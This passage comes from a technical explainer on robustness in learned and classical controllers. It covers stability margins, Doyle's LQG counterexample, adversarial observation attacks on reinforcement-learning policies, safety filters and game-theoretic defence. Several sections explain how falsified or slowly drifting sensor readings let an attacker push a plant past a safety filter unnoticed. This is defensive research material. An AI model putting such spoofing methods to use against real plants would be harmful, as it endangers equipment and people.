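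Fernandes and colleagues intend this defence for decoy systems set up to attract intruders, because altered measurements could disturb a working plant. Even in a decoy, the changes must be small, or an attacker with a rough model of the motor would notice that the inputs and measurements do not match.

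## What robustness means and where learned controllers lose it

Clean data do not guarantee a robust controller. In the running example, a designer with untampered records and the cost x² + u² gets the gain k = 0.79, the best one for a = 1.2 and b = 1. Each step then multiplies the state by a − 0.79, so the loop is stable for every a between −0.21 and 1.79. This is a robustness guarantee, meaning that a property, here stability, holds for every plant in a specified set.

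Calling the controller robust is meaningful only if the interval is stated. With k = 0.79, it is robust against wear that can raise a to 1.4, but not against wear that can raise a to 1.9. The interval also applies only when b = 1. With a fixed at 1.2, the loop is stable for b between about 0.25 and 2.78, but it is not stable for every combination of a and b from the two intervals. For example, a plant with a = 1.7 and b = 0.5 lies inside both, yet its factor under k = 0.79 is 1.3, so it is unstable.

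The guaranteed property matters as much as the set over which it holds. At a = 1.7 and b = 1, the loop is stable, but its average cost is 9.4 per step instead of 1.95. A designer who needs the cost to stay below 3 can guarantee that only for a between about 0.12 and 1.46.

A set can also cover errors in the form of the equations, such as effects that the designer left out. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare describe such a set, which contains plants with arbitrarily many states, as long as they share the unstable behaviour of the designer's model. However, if only a few parameters are uncertain, this set is far larger than necessary, and the controller has to cope with plants that cannot occur.

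### Robustness and its neighbours

Several other properties are easy to confuse with robustness.

| Property | What it describes | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A guarantee for every case in a stated set | The loop is stable for every a between −0.21 and 1.79. |
| Reliability | How rarely parts fail | The sensor has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. |
| Resilience | Recovery after a guarantee has been broken | Commands stop for ten steps and a deviation of 1 grows to 6.2. Once they resume, it falls below 0.1 in five steps. |
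| Security | How hard it is for someone to interfere | An intruder needs a password to change the readings. |
| Average performance | The cost under typical conditions | The cost is 1.95 per step when a = 1.2. |

Good average performance is the property most likely to be mistaken for robustness. If 99 machines in 100 have a = 1.2 and the last has a = 1.9, a controller that leaves the last one unstable will probably still look excellent in a test on a handful of machines.

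Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, note that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no method for measuring robustness, and that the relevant international standard mainly suits tasks such as classification. For controllers trained by reinforcement learning, they propose measuring robustness by how much reward is lost and how many decisions change when the inputs are perturbed. They measure resilience by the area between the reward curves with and without the perturbation, which reflects both how far reward falls and how long it stays low. These measurements are useful, but they cover only the perturbations tested, and a guarantee must also cover the untested ones.

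### Stability margins and Doyle's counterexample

A stability margin measures how far the plant can depart from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the range of factors m by which the true effect of a command can differ from the modelled one. For k = 0.79 in the running example, this range is about 0.25 to 2.78. The delay margin is the longest delay at which the loop stays stable. The example remains stable if every reading arrives one step late, but if every reading arrives two steps late, deviations grow by about 10% a step.

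Margins are easy to compute for a linear model, but without a model, an engineer has to measure them. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes an experiment for measuring the delay margin. The engineer resets the plant near its resting point, runs the controller with an artificial delay, and checks whether the state returns. Repeating this with different delays narrows down the margin. Some of these runs will be unstable, which could damage the plant.

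An optimal controller has good margins if it measures the whole state continuously and minimises a quadratic cost. Postlethwaite (2000) explains in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* that the loop then stays stable when the effect of the commands grows by any factor or falls by half. Controllers that act at separate time steps approach these margins as the steps get shorter. The running example takes coarse steps, so its upper limit is a factor of 2.78.

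The good margins are guaranteed only when the controller measures the whole state. When it has to estimate part of the state from noisy readings, the optimal design, called LQG, combines a Kalman filter, which is the best estimator for a linear plant with Gaussian noise, with the best gain for the estimated state. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this design has no guaranteed margins, although many control engineers had hoped it would inherit those of the full-state design.

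Doyle's plant has only two states, x₁ and x₂. The first changes at the rate x₁ + x₂ + w and the second at the rate x₂ + u + w, where u is the control input and w is noise with variance s. The sensor measures x₁ with added noise of variance 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q penalises deviations more heavily. The optimal controller multiplies both estimated states by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal estimator corrects both state estimates by d = 2 + √(4 + s) times the prediction error.

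Now suppose the true effect of each command is m times what the model assumes. The derivation in *no gain margins lqg* (2017), a worked version of the example, shows that the loop can be stable only if

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

The second condition requires m to be less than 1 + 1/(df). With q = s = 60, both gains are 10, and an actuator 1% too strong makes the loop unstable. Raising q and s to 9,600 raises both gains to 100 and reduces the excess strength needed for instability to 0.01%. The estimator predicts the effect of each command as if m were 1, and the product of the two gains multiplies the resulting error. If the controller could measure both states, the loop with f = 100 would be stable for any m above 0.04.

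Smaller weights help only up to a point. Even with q and s close to zero, both gains are about 4 and the upper limit is 1.06, so part of the difficulty lies in the plant. The example shows that a designer who has found the optimum still has to check the margins, though not that every LQG controller is fragile. It also helped motivate the robust design methods that limit the worst-case gain.

### Learning without a model does not remove the fragility

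A controller learned by trial and error can still be sensitive to small changes in the plant, even though it never uses the plant's equations. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Doyle's plant with a time step of 0.1 seconds. The optimal controller was stable only for m between 0.9802 and 1.0007. They then searched for a policy with four parameters, starting from 30,000 random points and improving each in 100 steps. The best policy had a cost function value about 8% above the optimum and was stable for m between 0.9633 and 1.0109.

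The learned policy is therefore nearly as fragile, because the search optimises performance on one plant and does not reward a policy for also working on a slightly different one. To save time, the search used exact scores and gradients where a real learner would estimate them from trials, so poor learning cannot explain the result. A robot company could train a policy on one robot, or in a simulator, without noticing that it may fail on the next robot off the production line.

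To address this, Venkataraman and Seiler randomly perturb the commands during training, so that the policy has to work even when its commands don't have quite the expected effect. This widened the margins on Doyle's plant and on a simple model of a flexible structure. Stronger perturbations make the policy more robust but worsen its performance on the original plant. The trainer still has to choose the size of the perturbations, which amounts to choosing the set of plants on which the policy should work.

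Learning to control a fragile plant can also take a lot of data. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) derived a lower bound on the performance lost when a controller is learned from recorded data. The bound grows with how sensitive performance is to errors in the plant's parameters, and shrinks as the data become more informative about those parameters. It applies to any algorithm that turns the records into a stabilising linear controller, so giving a network a longer history of readings does not avoid it. For variants of Doyle's plant, Lee and colleagues worked out when fragility means that learning needs a lot of data. The practical conclusions are that experiments should excite the parameters that matter most for the control task, and that changing the plant, for example with a better-placed sensor, may be cheaper than collecting more data.

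### Policies that receive false observations

In the cases so far, the plant differed from the model but the sensor readings were accurate. A second weakness of neural-network policies is that a small change in an observation can cause a large change in the action. An attacker can exploit this by changing data on the communication network or by altering an object that a camera records, such as a road sign.

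The standard description of attacks on a controller's observations comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). In an ordinary Markov decision process, the plant is in a state s, the policy π chooses an action a, and the plant moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a) and yields a reward R. The goal is to maximize total reward, with rewards t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. In a state-adversarial Markov decision process, the policy receives a false state ŝ, which an adversary picks from a set B(s) around s. The policy chooses its action based on ŝ, but the plant's next state still depends on that action and the true state s.

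*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) stresses that this differs from the robust Markov decision process, in which the worst case is taken over the plant's transition probabilities. In the running example, the first adversary changes the reading of x and the second changes a, and a policy can withstand one but fail against the other.

For a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues showed how to compute the strongest adversary. Let V(s) be the total reward that the policy still earns from state s under that adversary. It satisfies

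V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

The computation starts with any guess for V. For each state, it goes through every false observation the adversary may send, computes the policy's response and what would follow, and keeps the lowest result as the new guess. Repeating this for all states converges to the true V. In the running example, with readings that may be wrong by 2, an adversary who wants to keep the state far from its target reports x − 2 whenever x is positive. With k = 0.79 and no noise, this holds the state at about 2.7.

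Calculating the strongest adversary requires the transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. For larger problems, attackers use reinforcement learning to train a second policy, with the controller's losses as its reward. The resulting adversary is strong but not guaranteed to be the strongest.

Finding the best policy is harder than finding the best attack. Suppose a vehicle has to turn left in state A and right in state B, and the adversary can make either state look like the other. If the policy acts on the observed state, the adversary can make it turn the wrong way every time. Always turning left succeeds only in A, always turning right succeeds only in B, and tossing a coin succeeds half the time in both, so none of these policies is best in both states. Zhang and colleagues proved that a policy that is best in every state may not exist, and that for some random policies,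 no deterministic policy does at least as well in every state. Their proof covers policies that use only the current observation, and adversaries whose choice depends only on the current state.

A defender therefore has to decide which states matter most, or settle for limiting the loss. Zhang and colleagues bounded the loss by a constant times the largest change a false observation can cause in the policy's action probabilities. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that this constant was wrong. They proved a corrected bound that uses the average change over the states the policy visits, with the constant 2 R_max / (1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible absolute reward.

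With γ = 0.99, the corrected constant is 20,000 R_max. Since the total reward lies between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, the bound is informative only if false observations shift the action probabilities by less than 1% on average. It is too loose to certify most policies, but it gives a reason to reduce that shift during training.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training exposes a policy to false observations while it learns. Zhang and colleagues report that copying the method from image recognition often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, earlier work had raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5.

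Learned controllers lose robustness partly because the effects of false observations accumulate. A classifier that misreads an image makes one mistake, but a controller that takes a wrong action also changes every later state. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attack that is too strong during training can make the task impossible, leaving the policy nothing to learn from, while one that is too weak gives no meaningful robustness.

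A less demanding approach adds to the training objective a penalty for changing the action when the observation changes slightly. It needs no attacker during training and no extra trial runs. The weight of the penalty sets the balance between ordinary performance and robustness. Developers usually try several weights and fix one, but Andam and colleagues adjust the weight during training. They raise it when the estimated loss under attack exceeds a tolerance and lower it otherwise.

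They compared eight training methods on three standard simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the one-legged Hopper. For each method and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers with different settings, while the earlier studies they cite used at most a few hundred. The table gives the scores of three methods without an attack and under the most damaging type of attack.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
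|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, fixed weight | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Penalty, adjusted weight | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| Worst-case objective with penalty, adjusted weight | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

On Walker2d, the policy trained with a fixed penalty scored very well without an attack but lost 93% of its score under one, even though the attacker could change each number in the observation by at most 0.05. Adjusting the penalty's weight prevented most of that loss, but on Hopper even the best method lost 43%. These results somewhat overstate the robustness of every method, because Andam and colleagues report the most robust policy of those they tested.

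The tolerance is a training target, not a guarantee. The Walker2d policy with the adjusted penalty had a tolerance of 10% but lost 33%, partly because the practical algorithm drops some terms of the bound and estimates others from samples.

### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

An attack gives only a lower bound on how far performance can fall. If all of a tester's attacks fail, the policy may be robust or the attacks may be poor. In the running example with k = 2.1, well-chosen sensor errors pushed the state more than four times as far from its target as random errors of the same size.

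The damage an attack does depends heavily on its type. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for testing policies under attack, notes that attacks which refine a perturbation over several steps do more damage than single-step ones, and that changing only a few features of an observation can be enough to cause harm. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for policies that plan with a learned model, warns that apparent robustness can depend strongly on how it is tested. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites evidence from video games that even leading robustly trained policies remained vulnerable to changes in certain directions, and that these directions did not depend on the policy under attack.

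Thorough testing also takes a lot of computing time. Andam and colleagues used about 1,382 processor-hours for each method and robot to train and run the 2,328 attackers, even though the policies were small and the simulated robots were simple.

Certification proves that performance cannot fall below some level. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes such proofs from empirical defences, which change the training without guaranteeing the result. If a certificate guarantees a score of 1,000 and the best known attack lowers the score to 3,000, the true worst case lies between the two.

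A common first step is to bound the policy's output. For the rule u = −0.79x and a reading between 0.9 and 1.1, the command must lie between −0.869 and −0.711. For a neural network, software propagates such ranges layer by layer. The resulting bounds always contain the true output but can be wider than necessary. If two neurons both output x and the next neuron subtracts one from the other, the true result is 0, but treating the two ranges separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. More refined methods track such dependencies but require more computation.

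How far a bounded command error can move the state depends on the plant. If readings in the running example are wrong by at most 0.1, the command is wrong by at most 0.079. Without noise, this command error can move the state by at most 0.13 when a = 1.2, by up to 0.88 when a = 1.7, and without limit when a = 1.8. To certify the whole loop, an engineer therefore needs a set of possible plants as well as a certified network.

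### Safety filters

Learned policies are hard to certify, so engineers often leave the policy as it is and add a safety filter that checks each command before it reaches the actuators. If a command would take the system out of a set of safe states, the filter replaces it. The safety guarantee comes from the filter, so the policy can be as complex as its designers like.

The Simplex architecture does this with two controllers. A complex controller normally runs the plant, and a monitor switches to a simple, trusted one while the simple one can still return the plant to a safe state. Schoellig and colleagues describe a similar method in reinforcement learning, called shielding. One version simulates applying the policy's command and then switching to a backup controller. If the simulated plant stays safe, the shield allows the command. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately.

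A control barrier function corrects commands more gently. It is a function h(x) that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set, and the filter allows a command only if

h(x(t+1)) − h(x(t)) ≥ −α h(x(t)), with α between 0 and 1.

In each step, the plant may cover at most a fraction α of its remaining distance to the edge of the safe set. If the policy's command would break this rule, the filter applies the nearest command that satisfies it.

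Suppose for now that the running example has no noise and must stay within 10 of its target. Let h(x) = 10 − |x| and α = 0.5. At x = 8 the distance to the limit is 2, and the state may cover at most half of that in one step, so the next state may be at most 9. Without a command the plant would move to 9.6, so the filter requires u ≤ −0.6. The filter leaves a command of −6 unchanged and replaces a command of 0 with −0.6.

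This works only if the actuator is strong enough. If commands are limited to ±1.5, the filter allows the plant to reach 9.5, where it needs a command of −1.65, which the actuator cannot deliver. Reachability analysis prevents this by working backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which the plant can no longer avoid them. In this example, the safe states are those within 7.5 of the target, where the strongest command can at least cancel the 20% growth. A plant at x = 8 is still inside its limit of 10, but it will cross that limit within nine steps whatever the controller does.

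Reachability analysis finds the largest safe set, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A barrier function requires less computation, though it usually covers only part of that set and can be hard to find for a nonlinear plant. Predictive safety filters search at each step for a plan that starts with the policy's command and ends in a small region known to be safe, so they do their computation during operation instead of computing the full safe set in advance.

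### What every filter takes for granted

All these filters predict the next state from the current one, so they need a trustworthy state estimate and a model with a known error bound. At x = 8, a filter built on a = 1.2 allows u = −0.6. If a is really 1.4, the plant moves to 10.6 and leaves the safe set. A filter designed for every a up to 1.4 would require u ≤ −2.2.

Robust versions of each filter build in such bounds, which shrinks the safe set. The table shows the largest safe set for the running example when commands cannot exceed 1.5. It assumes bounded disturbances, because no filter can give an absolute guarantee against Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit.

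| What the filter has to allow for | Largest safe set |
|---|---|
| Nothing: exact model, no disturbance, exact readings | within 7.5 of the target |
| a anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4 | within 3.75 |
| Disturbances of up to 1 | within 2.5 |
| Both of these | within 1.25 |
| Disturbances of up to 1 and readings wrong by up to 2 | none |

In the last row, the state could be 2 above or 2 below the reading, and no single command is safe for both.

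If the filter does not account for false readings, an attacker can defeat it even when its model is exact. Suppose the true state is 8 but the attacker makes the sensor report 5. The filter correctly calculates that a command of 1 would take the plant from 5 to 7, so it allows the command. Because the plant is actually at 8, it moves to 10.6.

The undetectable attack described earlier, in which the sensor error grows slowly, is worse. The reading stays near zero while the true state leaves the safe set, so the filter never intervenes. A filter therefore needs either some sensors that the attacker cannot reach or enough sensors overall to recover the state despite the false readings.

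### Learning the error bound during operation

Where does the bound on the model error come from when nobody knows the plant? A cautious guess gives a tiny safe set, and an optimistic one gives no safety. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, estimate the bound while the plant is running. Their method has three parts that run at different speeds:

1. About twice a second, a neural network learns the difference between a rough model and the plant's recent behaviour.
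2. Ten times a second, the algorithm compares the network's predictions with new data that the network has not trained on. It takes a high percentile of the recent errors, giving the newest ones more weight, as the error bound. Statisticians call this technique conformal prediction.
3. A hundred times a second, a barrier filter corrects the command so that it is safe for every model error within the bound.

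In simulation, a robot had to follow a circle inside an obstacle, so only the filter prevented a collision. An unknown force alternately pulled and pushed the robot. Over ten trials it never collided, and once settled it kept an average distance of 0.18 m from the obstacle. A worst-case filter was also safe but kept the robot 1.61 m away. With a carefully tuned older method, which assumes the model error has a known form, the robot spent 42.5% of the time inside the obstacle. Pan and colleagues also flew a 38-gram drone in a 7.6 m/s wind, and it kept a safe distance from two obstacles.

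The guarantee is weaker than this record suggests. In the simulations, the bound was meant to cover the true error only 60% of the time, because a higher target made the filter too cautious at the start. The target for the drone flights was 90%. At a hundred commands a second, the true error may still exceed that bound for about ten commands every second. Most of these errors are harmless, because an error must also point towards the obstacle to matter, but a long flight has many of them.

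The proof also assumes that the unknown part of the plant's dynamics changes smoothly, at a rate with a known limit, and does not depend on the command. In the running example, a may be unknown but b must be known. Pan and colleagues also tested the bound that follows strictly from these assumptions. Under the alternating force, it kept the robot 2.71 m from the obstacle, further than the worst-case filter did. The small distances and the drone flights relied on an approximate bound, whose validity depends on how well the algorithm estimates the true error from noisy data.

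Finally, the method assumes that nobody has tampered with the measurements. In the laboratory, a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position. If an attacker subtracts 3 from every reading in the running example, the false readings y follow y(t+1) = 1.2 y(t) + u(t) + 0.6, apart from noise. The learner can easily model the extra 0.6 as a steady push, so the prediction errors and the error bound both shrink. But a filter with a limit of 10 acts on the false readings and lets the true state reach 13.

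## What an optimal decision is when the plant is unknown and opposed

A safety filter rules out dangerous commands but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones is best. That depends on how the designer expects the disturbances to behave. Researchers use "optimal" in four senses, and a controller that is optimal in one sense can do badly in another.

| Sense of "optimal" | Question it answers | Who favours it |
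|---|---|---|
| Least average cost | Which controller costs least when disturbances are random with known statistics? | Classical optimal control |
| Least worst-case cost | How much harm can a disturbance of a given size do? | Robust control |
| Least regret | How much more did the controller pay than the best one chosen in hindsight? | Online learning, a branch of machine learning |
| Equilibrium of a game | Which rules would neither side want to change on its own? | Game theory and much of security research |

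For a known linear plant with random noise and a quadratic cost, the feedback u = −kx with the right gain is the best of all policies, including nonlinear ones and those that use past measurements (*Making Non-Stochastic Control (Almost) as Easy as Stochastic*, 2020). The optimal policy changes when an opponent chooses the disturbance.

### The cost of preparing for the worst

Take the running example with the cost x² + u² per step. Under the best controller, the future cost p x² from the Q-learning example must equal the smallest value of x² + u² + p(ax + bu)² that any command u can achieve. Working out that minimum gives the Riccati equation and the gain:

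p = 1 + a²p / (1 + b²p), k = abp / (1 + b²p).

With a = 1.2 and b = 1, starting from p = 1 and repeatedly substituting the latest value into the right-hand side of the equation gives 1.72, 1.91 and 1.95, and p settles at 1.952. The gain is then 0.79, and the average cost per step, p times the noise variance, is 1.95. Q-learning reached the same values without being given a or b.

The worst-case gain is the square root of the largest possible ratio of total x² + u² to total w², for a plant that starts at rest. When k is between 0.2 and 1.2, the most harmful disturbance is a constant push, because each push adds to the deviation left by the last. With k = 0.79, a constant push of 1 holds the state at 1.68 and x² + u² at 4.63 per step, so the worst-case gain is √4.63 = 2.15. Random noise with the same mean square produces an average x² + u² of only 1.95 per step.

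To design against such pushes, engineers imagine an opponent who adds a disturbance δ and pays a price c for each unit of δ². The controller tries to minimise the total of x² + u² − cδ², and the opponent tries to maximise it. *The Power of Linear Controllers in LQR Control* (2020) describes worst-case control as a game of this kind. Suppose the plant would have moved to y without the opponent, and the future cost from each state is P x². The opponent then picks the δ that maximises P(y + δ)² − cδ². As long as P is below c, the maximum is M y² with M = P / (1 − P/c). The game Riccati equation is therefore the ordinary one with the future cost inflated from P to M:

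P = 1 + a²M / (1 + b²M), k = abM / (1 + b²M).

With c = 4, the same repeated substitution gives P = 2.19, M = 4.86 and k = 1.00. A solution for a given c guarantees a worst-case gain below √c. Here that bound is 2, and the actual worst-case gain is 1.77.

| Price c | Gain k | Average cost | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 0.79 | 1.95 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.08 | 1.77 |
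| Just above 2.44 | 1.20 | 2.44 | 1.56 |

Below a price of 2.44 the equation has no valid solution, so no controller can bring the worst-case gain under 1.56.

Whether k = 1.00 is a better choice than k = 0.79 depends on how often someone attacks. At c = 4, the opponent's best strategy adds pushes with a mean square of 1.86 on top of the noise. Against the worst opponent limited to that mean square, the cost per step is 12.3 with k = 1.00 and 13.8 with k = 0.79. Choosing k = 1.00 thus lowers the cost by about 1.5 per step under attack, but raises it by 0.13 when there is no attack. It is the better choice if such an opponent is active more than about 8% of the time. The calculation covers only an opponent who pushes the plant, not one who falsifies readings.

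### When the trade-off is large

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies how much average performance a robust controller gives up on linear plants of any size. It starts from an exact formula for the extra average cost. In the running example, this cost is the variance of the state under the robust gain, times the squared difference between the two gains, times 1 + b²p. With c = 4, this gives 1.04 × 0.202² × 2.95 = 0.125, which matches the table.

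An upper and a lower bound follow from this formula, but they hold only when the price is high enough (above 4 in the running example). Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/c². Doubling c from 10 to 20 in that example cuts the extra cost from 0.016 to 0.004.

The bounds also depend on the plant. The upper bound rises if commands can barely move the state in some direction, and the lower bound rises if disturbances build up strongly in some direction under the average-cost controller. A controllability Gramian measures both effects by adding up, in a matrix, how far inputs or disturbances can move the state in each direction over time.

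Weakening the actuator in the running example makes the first effect visible. With b = 1 and c = 10, robustness adds 0.8% to the average cost. With b = 0.5 and the same c, it adds 20%, raising the cost from 3.81 to 4.55. Robustness also reduces the weaker plant's worst-case gain more, from 4.0 to 3.0, compared with 2.15 to 1.99 for the original. A designer who can afford a stronger actuator may not have to choose between low average cost and robustness.

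Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, proved similar bounds for estimating the state, where the difficulty comes from directions of the state that the sensors barely register. In their simulations, weak actuation and weak sensing together made the trade-off worse. They know of no numerical method that provably finds the best robust controller when part of the state is unmeasured, but an algorithm that adjusts the unknowns in turn works well in practice.

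### Judging a learner in hindsight

A learner that doesn't know a and b cannot solve either Riccati equation at the start. Researchers therefore often judge it by its regret, which compares its total cost J over a run with that of the best controller in a reference class Π:

Regret = J(learner) − min over π in Π of J(π).

The best controller is the one that would have had the lowest total cost on the disturbances that actually occurred. If regret grows more slowly than running time, the learner's average cost per step approaches or falls below that of the best controller. *The Power of Linear Controllers in LQR Control* names adaptability as the main advantage of this standard, because the comparison holds however the disturbances arise.

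Regret can also measure the performance lost to excessive caution. *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (2022) found that the extra cost of a worst-case controller grows with the difference between the disturbance it is designed for and the one that occurs. *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control* (2020) minimises the largest regret per unit of disturbance energy instead of the largest cost. This criterion doesn't penalise a controller for costs that the benchmark controller would also have incurred.

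A learner can have low regret and still perform poorly if the reference class contains no good controller. Suppose a constant push of 1 acts on the running example, and the reference class is the set of all fixed gains. The cost per step is 4.63 for the gain k = 0.79 and 1.50 for k = 2.1, so a learner that stays at 0.79 has a regret of at least 3,100 after 1,000 steps. But no fixed gain has a cost below 1.46, while a controller that also applies a constant counter-push has a cost of only 0.96. A learner could therefore have zero regret and a cost about 50% higher than that controller's.

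*Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (2025) makes the same criticism for costs that change over time, where the usual benchmark, a fixed linear controller, may perform poorly. At the other extreme, *Robust Regret Optimal Control* (2023) uses a benchmark that knows the whole disturbance in advance. No real controller can match it, but the gap shows how much performance a controller loses by not knowing the future disturbance.

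### The price of starting without a stabilising controller

Most regret guarantees assume that the learner starts with a controller that already stabilises the plant. In *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Chen and Hazan (2020) studied a learner with no such controller, no simulator and only a single uninterrupted run. They proved that, even without noise, for every learning algorithm there is a linear plant on which the algorithm's regret is at least exponential in the size of the system.

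Their hard plant has d states and follows x(t+1) = A x(t) + u(t), so the controller can push every state directly. Someone who knew A would apply u = −Ax and bring the plant to rest in one step. But the entries of A are random numbers that the learner doesn't know. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Each step shows the learner how A acts on the current state. The proof even lets the learner see how A acts on each past command.
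2. The plant moves partly in directions that these observations don't cover. Nothing seen so far predicts that part of the motion, so the command cannot cancel it.
3. With high probability, the squared length of this uncancelled part at least doubles at every step.
4. After d/8 steps the squared length of the state is at least 2^(d/8 − 1), and the learner still has most of A to discover.

For 400 states, this is about 560 trillion after 50 steps. Choosing commands at random doesn't help, because no command can cancel a motion that the learner cannot predict. The running example doesn't have this problem because it has only one direction. If b is known and there is no noise, the learner can find a from a single step and bring the state to zero with its next command.

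Chen and Hazan also give an algorithm whose regret comes close to this limit, even when an adversary chooses bounded disturbances. It sends a strong pulse through one actuator at a time, each large enough to make the effects of what came before negligible, and estimates A and B from the responses. It then computes a stabilising controller, waits for the state to shrink and switches to an ordinary online learning method. The pulses can be exponentially large, and Chen and Hazan leave open whether a learner could do as well with smaller ones. A real actuator could not deliver pulses that large, and the plant would probably break or trip a safety device before they reached full size.

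If the learner starts with a known stabilising controller, its regret grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the system. The learner runs this controller and adds small probing inputs, and the state stays bounded however long the learning takes. Regret grows with the running time T roughly as T^(2/3), or as √T for the quadratic costs used here. The starting controller can perform poorly as long as it stabilises the system. In the running example, any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 would do.

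Many large plants are also easier to stabilise than Chen and Hazan's, which is unstable in nearly every direction. Hu, Wierman and Qu (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, showed that a learner can stabilise a plant by learning only its unstable part, so the number of samples depends mainly on the number of unstable directions. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024), in *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, extended this to plants with noise. If a plant has 1,000 states and three unstable directions, the state's growth during learning depends mainly on those three directions. All these results assume that the learner sees the true state, so they don't cover an attacker who falsifies readings during the start-up phase.

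### Learning both sides of the game

Reinforcement learning can solve the game between controller and opponent from data. For a nonlinear plant in continuous time, the counterpart of the game Riccati equation is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Suppose a plant with one state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)(u + α) + δ, where α is what an attacker adds to the command and δ is a disturbance. Let V(x) be the future cost from state x when all sides play their best. With prices c₁ and c₂ for α² and δ², the equation is

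0 = min over u, max over α and δ of { x² + u² − c₁α² − c₂δ² + V′(x) [f(x) + g(x)(u + α) + δ] }.

The first four terms are the cost at this moment, and the last is the rate at which V changes. If every player acts optimally, the cost and the rate of change sum to zero. The best responses all follow from the slope of V. The controller applies u = −g(x)V′(x)/2, which pushes the state towards lower future cost, while the attacker applies α = g(x)V′(x)/(2c₁), which pushes it towards higher future cost.

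The equation rarely has a closed-form solution, so the learner approximates V with a neural network called a critic. A second network, the actor, turns the critic's estimate into commands. Vamvoudakis and Kokolakis adjust both networks at the same time while the plant runs. The computation includes the opponent's policy, which is useful because the learner cannot make a real attacker try particular signals. Zhou and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method works without an adjustable attack signal.

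*Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Vu and Doan, 2026) uses only a critic, since the controller's, attacker's and disturbance's policies all follow from the same V. The learner does not need f because it can compare the change in V over a short interval with the cost accumulated during that interval. The penalty on the input is chosen to keep the controller's commands within the actuator's limits. Vu and Doan prove that the learning error and the state both become small within a time that does not depend on their initial values. In their test on a two-link robot, the state recovered quickly and the commands stayed within the limits.

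These guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The designer knows g, the effect of commands on the plant, and only f is unknown.
- The attacker alters commands but not the measured state.
- Attacks and disturbances have finite total energy, which excludes a constant push that never ends.
- The state stays inside a chosen region while the learner works. Vu and Doan do not prove that it will.
- Data recorded before deployment yield a controller that already stabilises the plant.

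The last assumption avoids the exponential start-up cost, but it lets an attacker who can poison those records corrupt the starting point.

For linear plants, *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) presents an algorithm that requires neither matrix in advance. The algorithm estimates the plant by least squares and accepts only models for which the game has a stabilising solution. The paper proves a regret bound, but assumes persistent excitation and a fully measured state.

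### Attackers who do not reason perfectly

These games assume that the attacker always finds the best attack. Vamvoudakis and Kokolakis consider this too strong an assumption for real opponents, who have limited information, time and ability. In *Control and game-theoretic methods for secure cyber-physical-human systems*, Kanellopoulos argues that models of limited reasoning predict attacks more realistically than an equilibrium does.

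In a zero-sum game, a defender who plays the equilibrium policy does at least as well against a clumsy attacker as against a perfect one, so the defender's guarantee does not depend on the attacker being rational. However, the defender may miss chances to exploit the attacker's mistakes.

Level-k models are one way to use that chance. A level-0 player follows some simple rule without thinking about the opponent, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, and so on. Cognitive-hierarchy models are similar, but each player responds to a mixture of all lower levels. Economists developed both to explain how people behave in experiments. *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016) applies the idea to power grids, where an attacker who misjudges which components matter most may not choose the equilibrium targets.

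Suppose a level-0 attacker in the running example adds random pushes with a mean square of 1.86. A level-1 defender responds with k = 0.79 and has a loss of 5.58 per step, compared with 5.94 for k = 1.00. Correctly guessing that the attacker is level-0 therefore reduces the loss by 0.36 per step. If the attacker instead chooses the most harmful pushes, the same guess increases the loss by about 1.5 per step, so the defender should be more than 81% sure of the guess before using k = 0.79.

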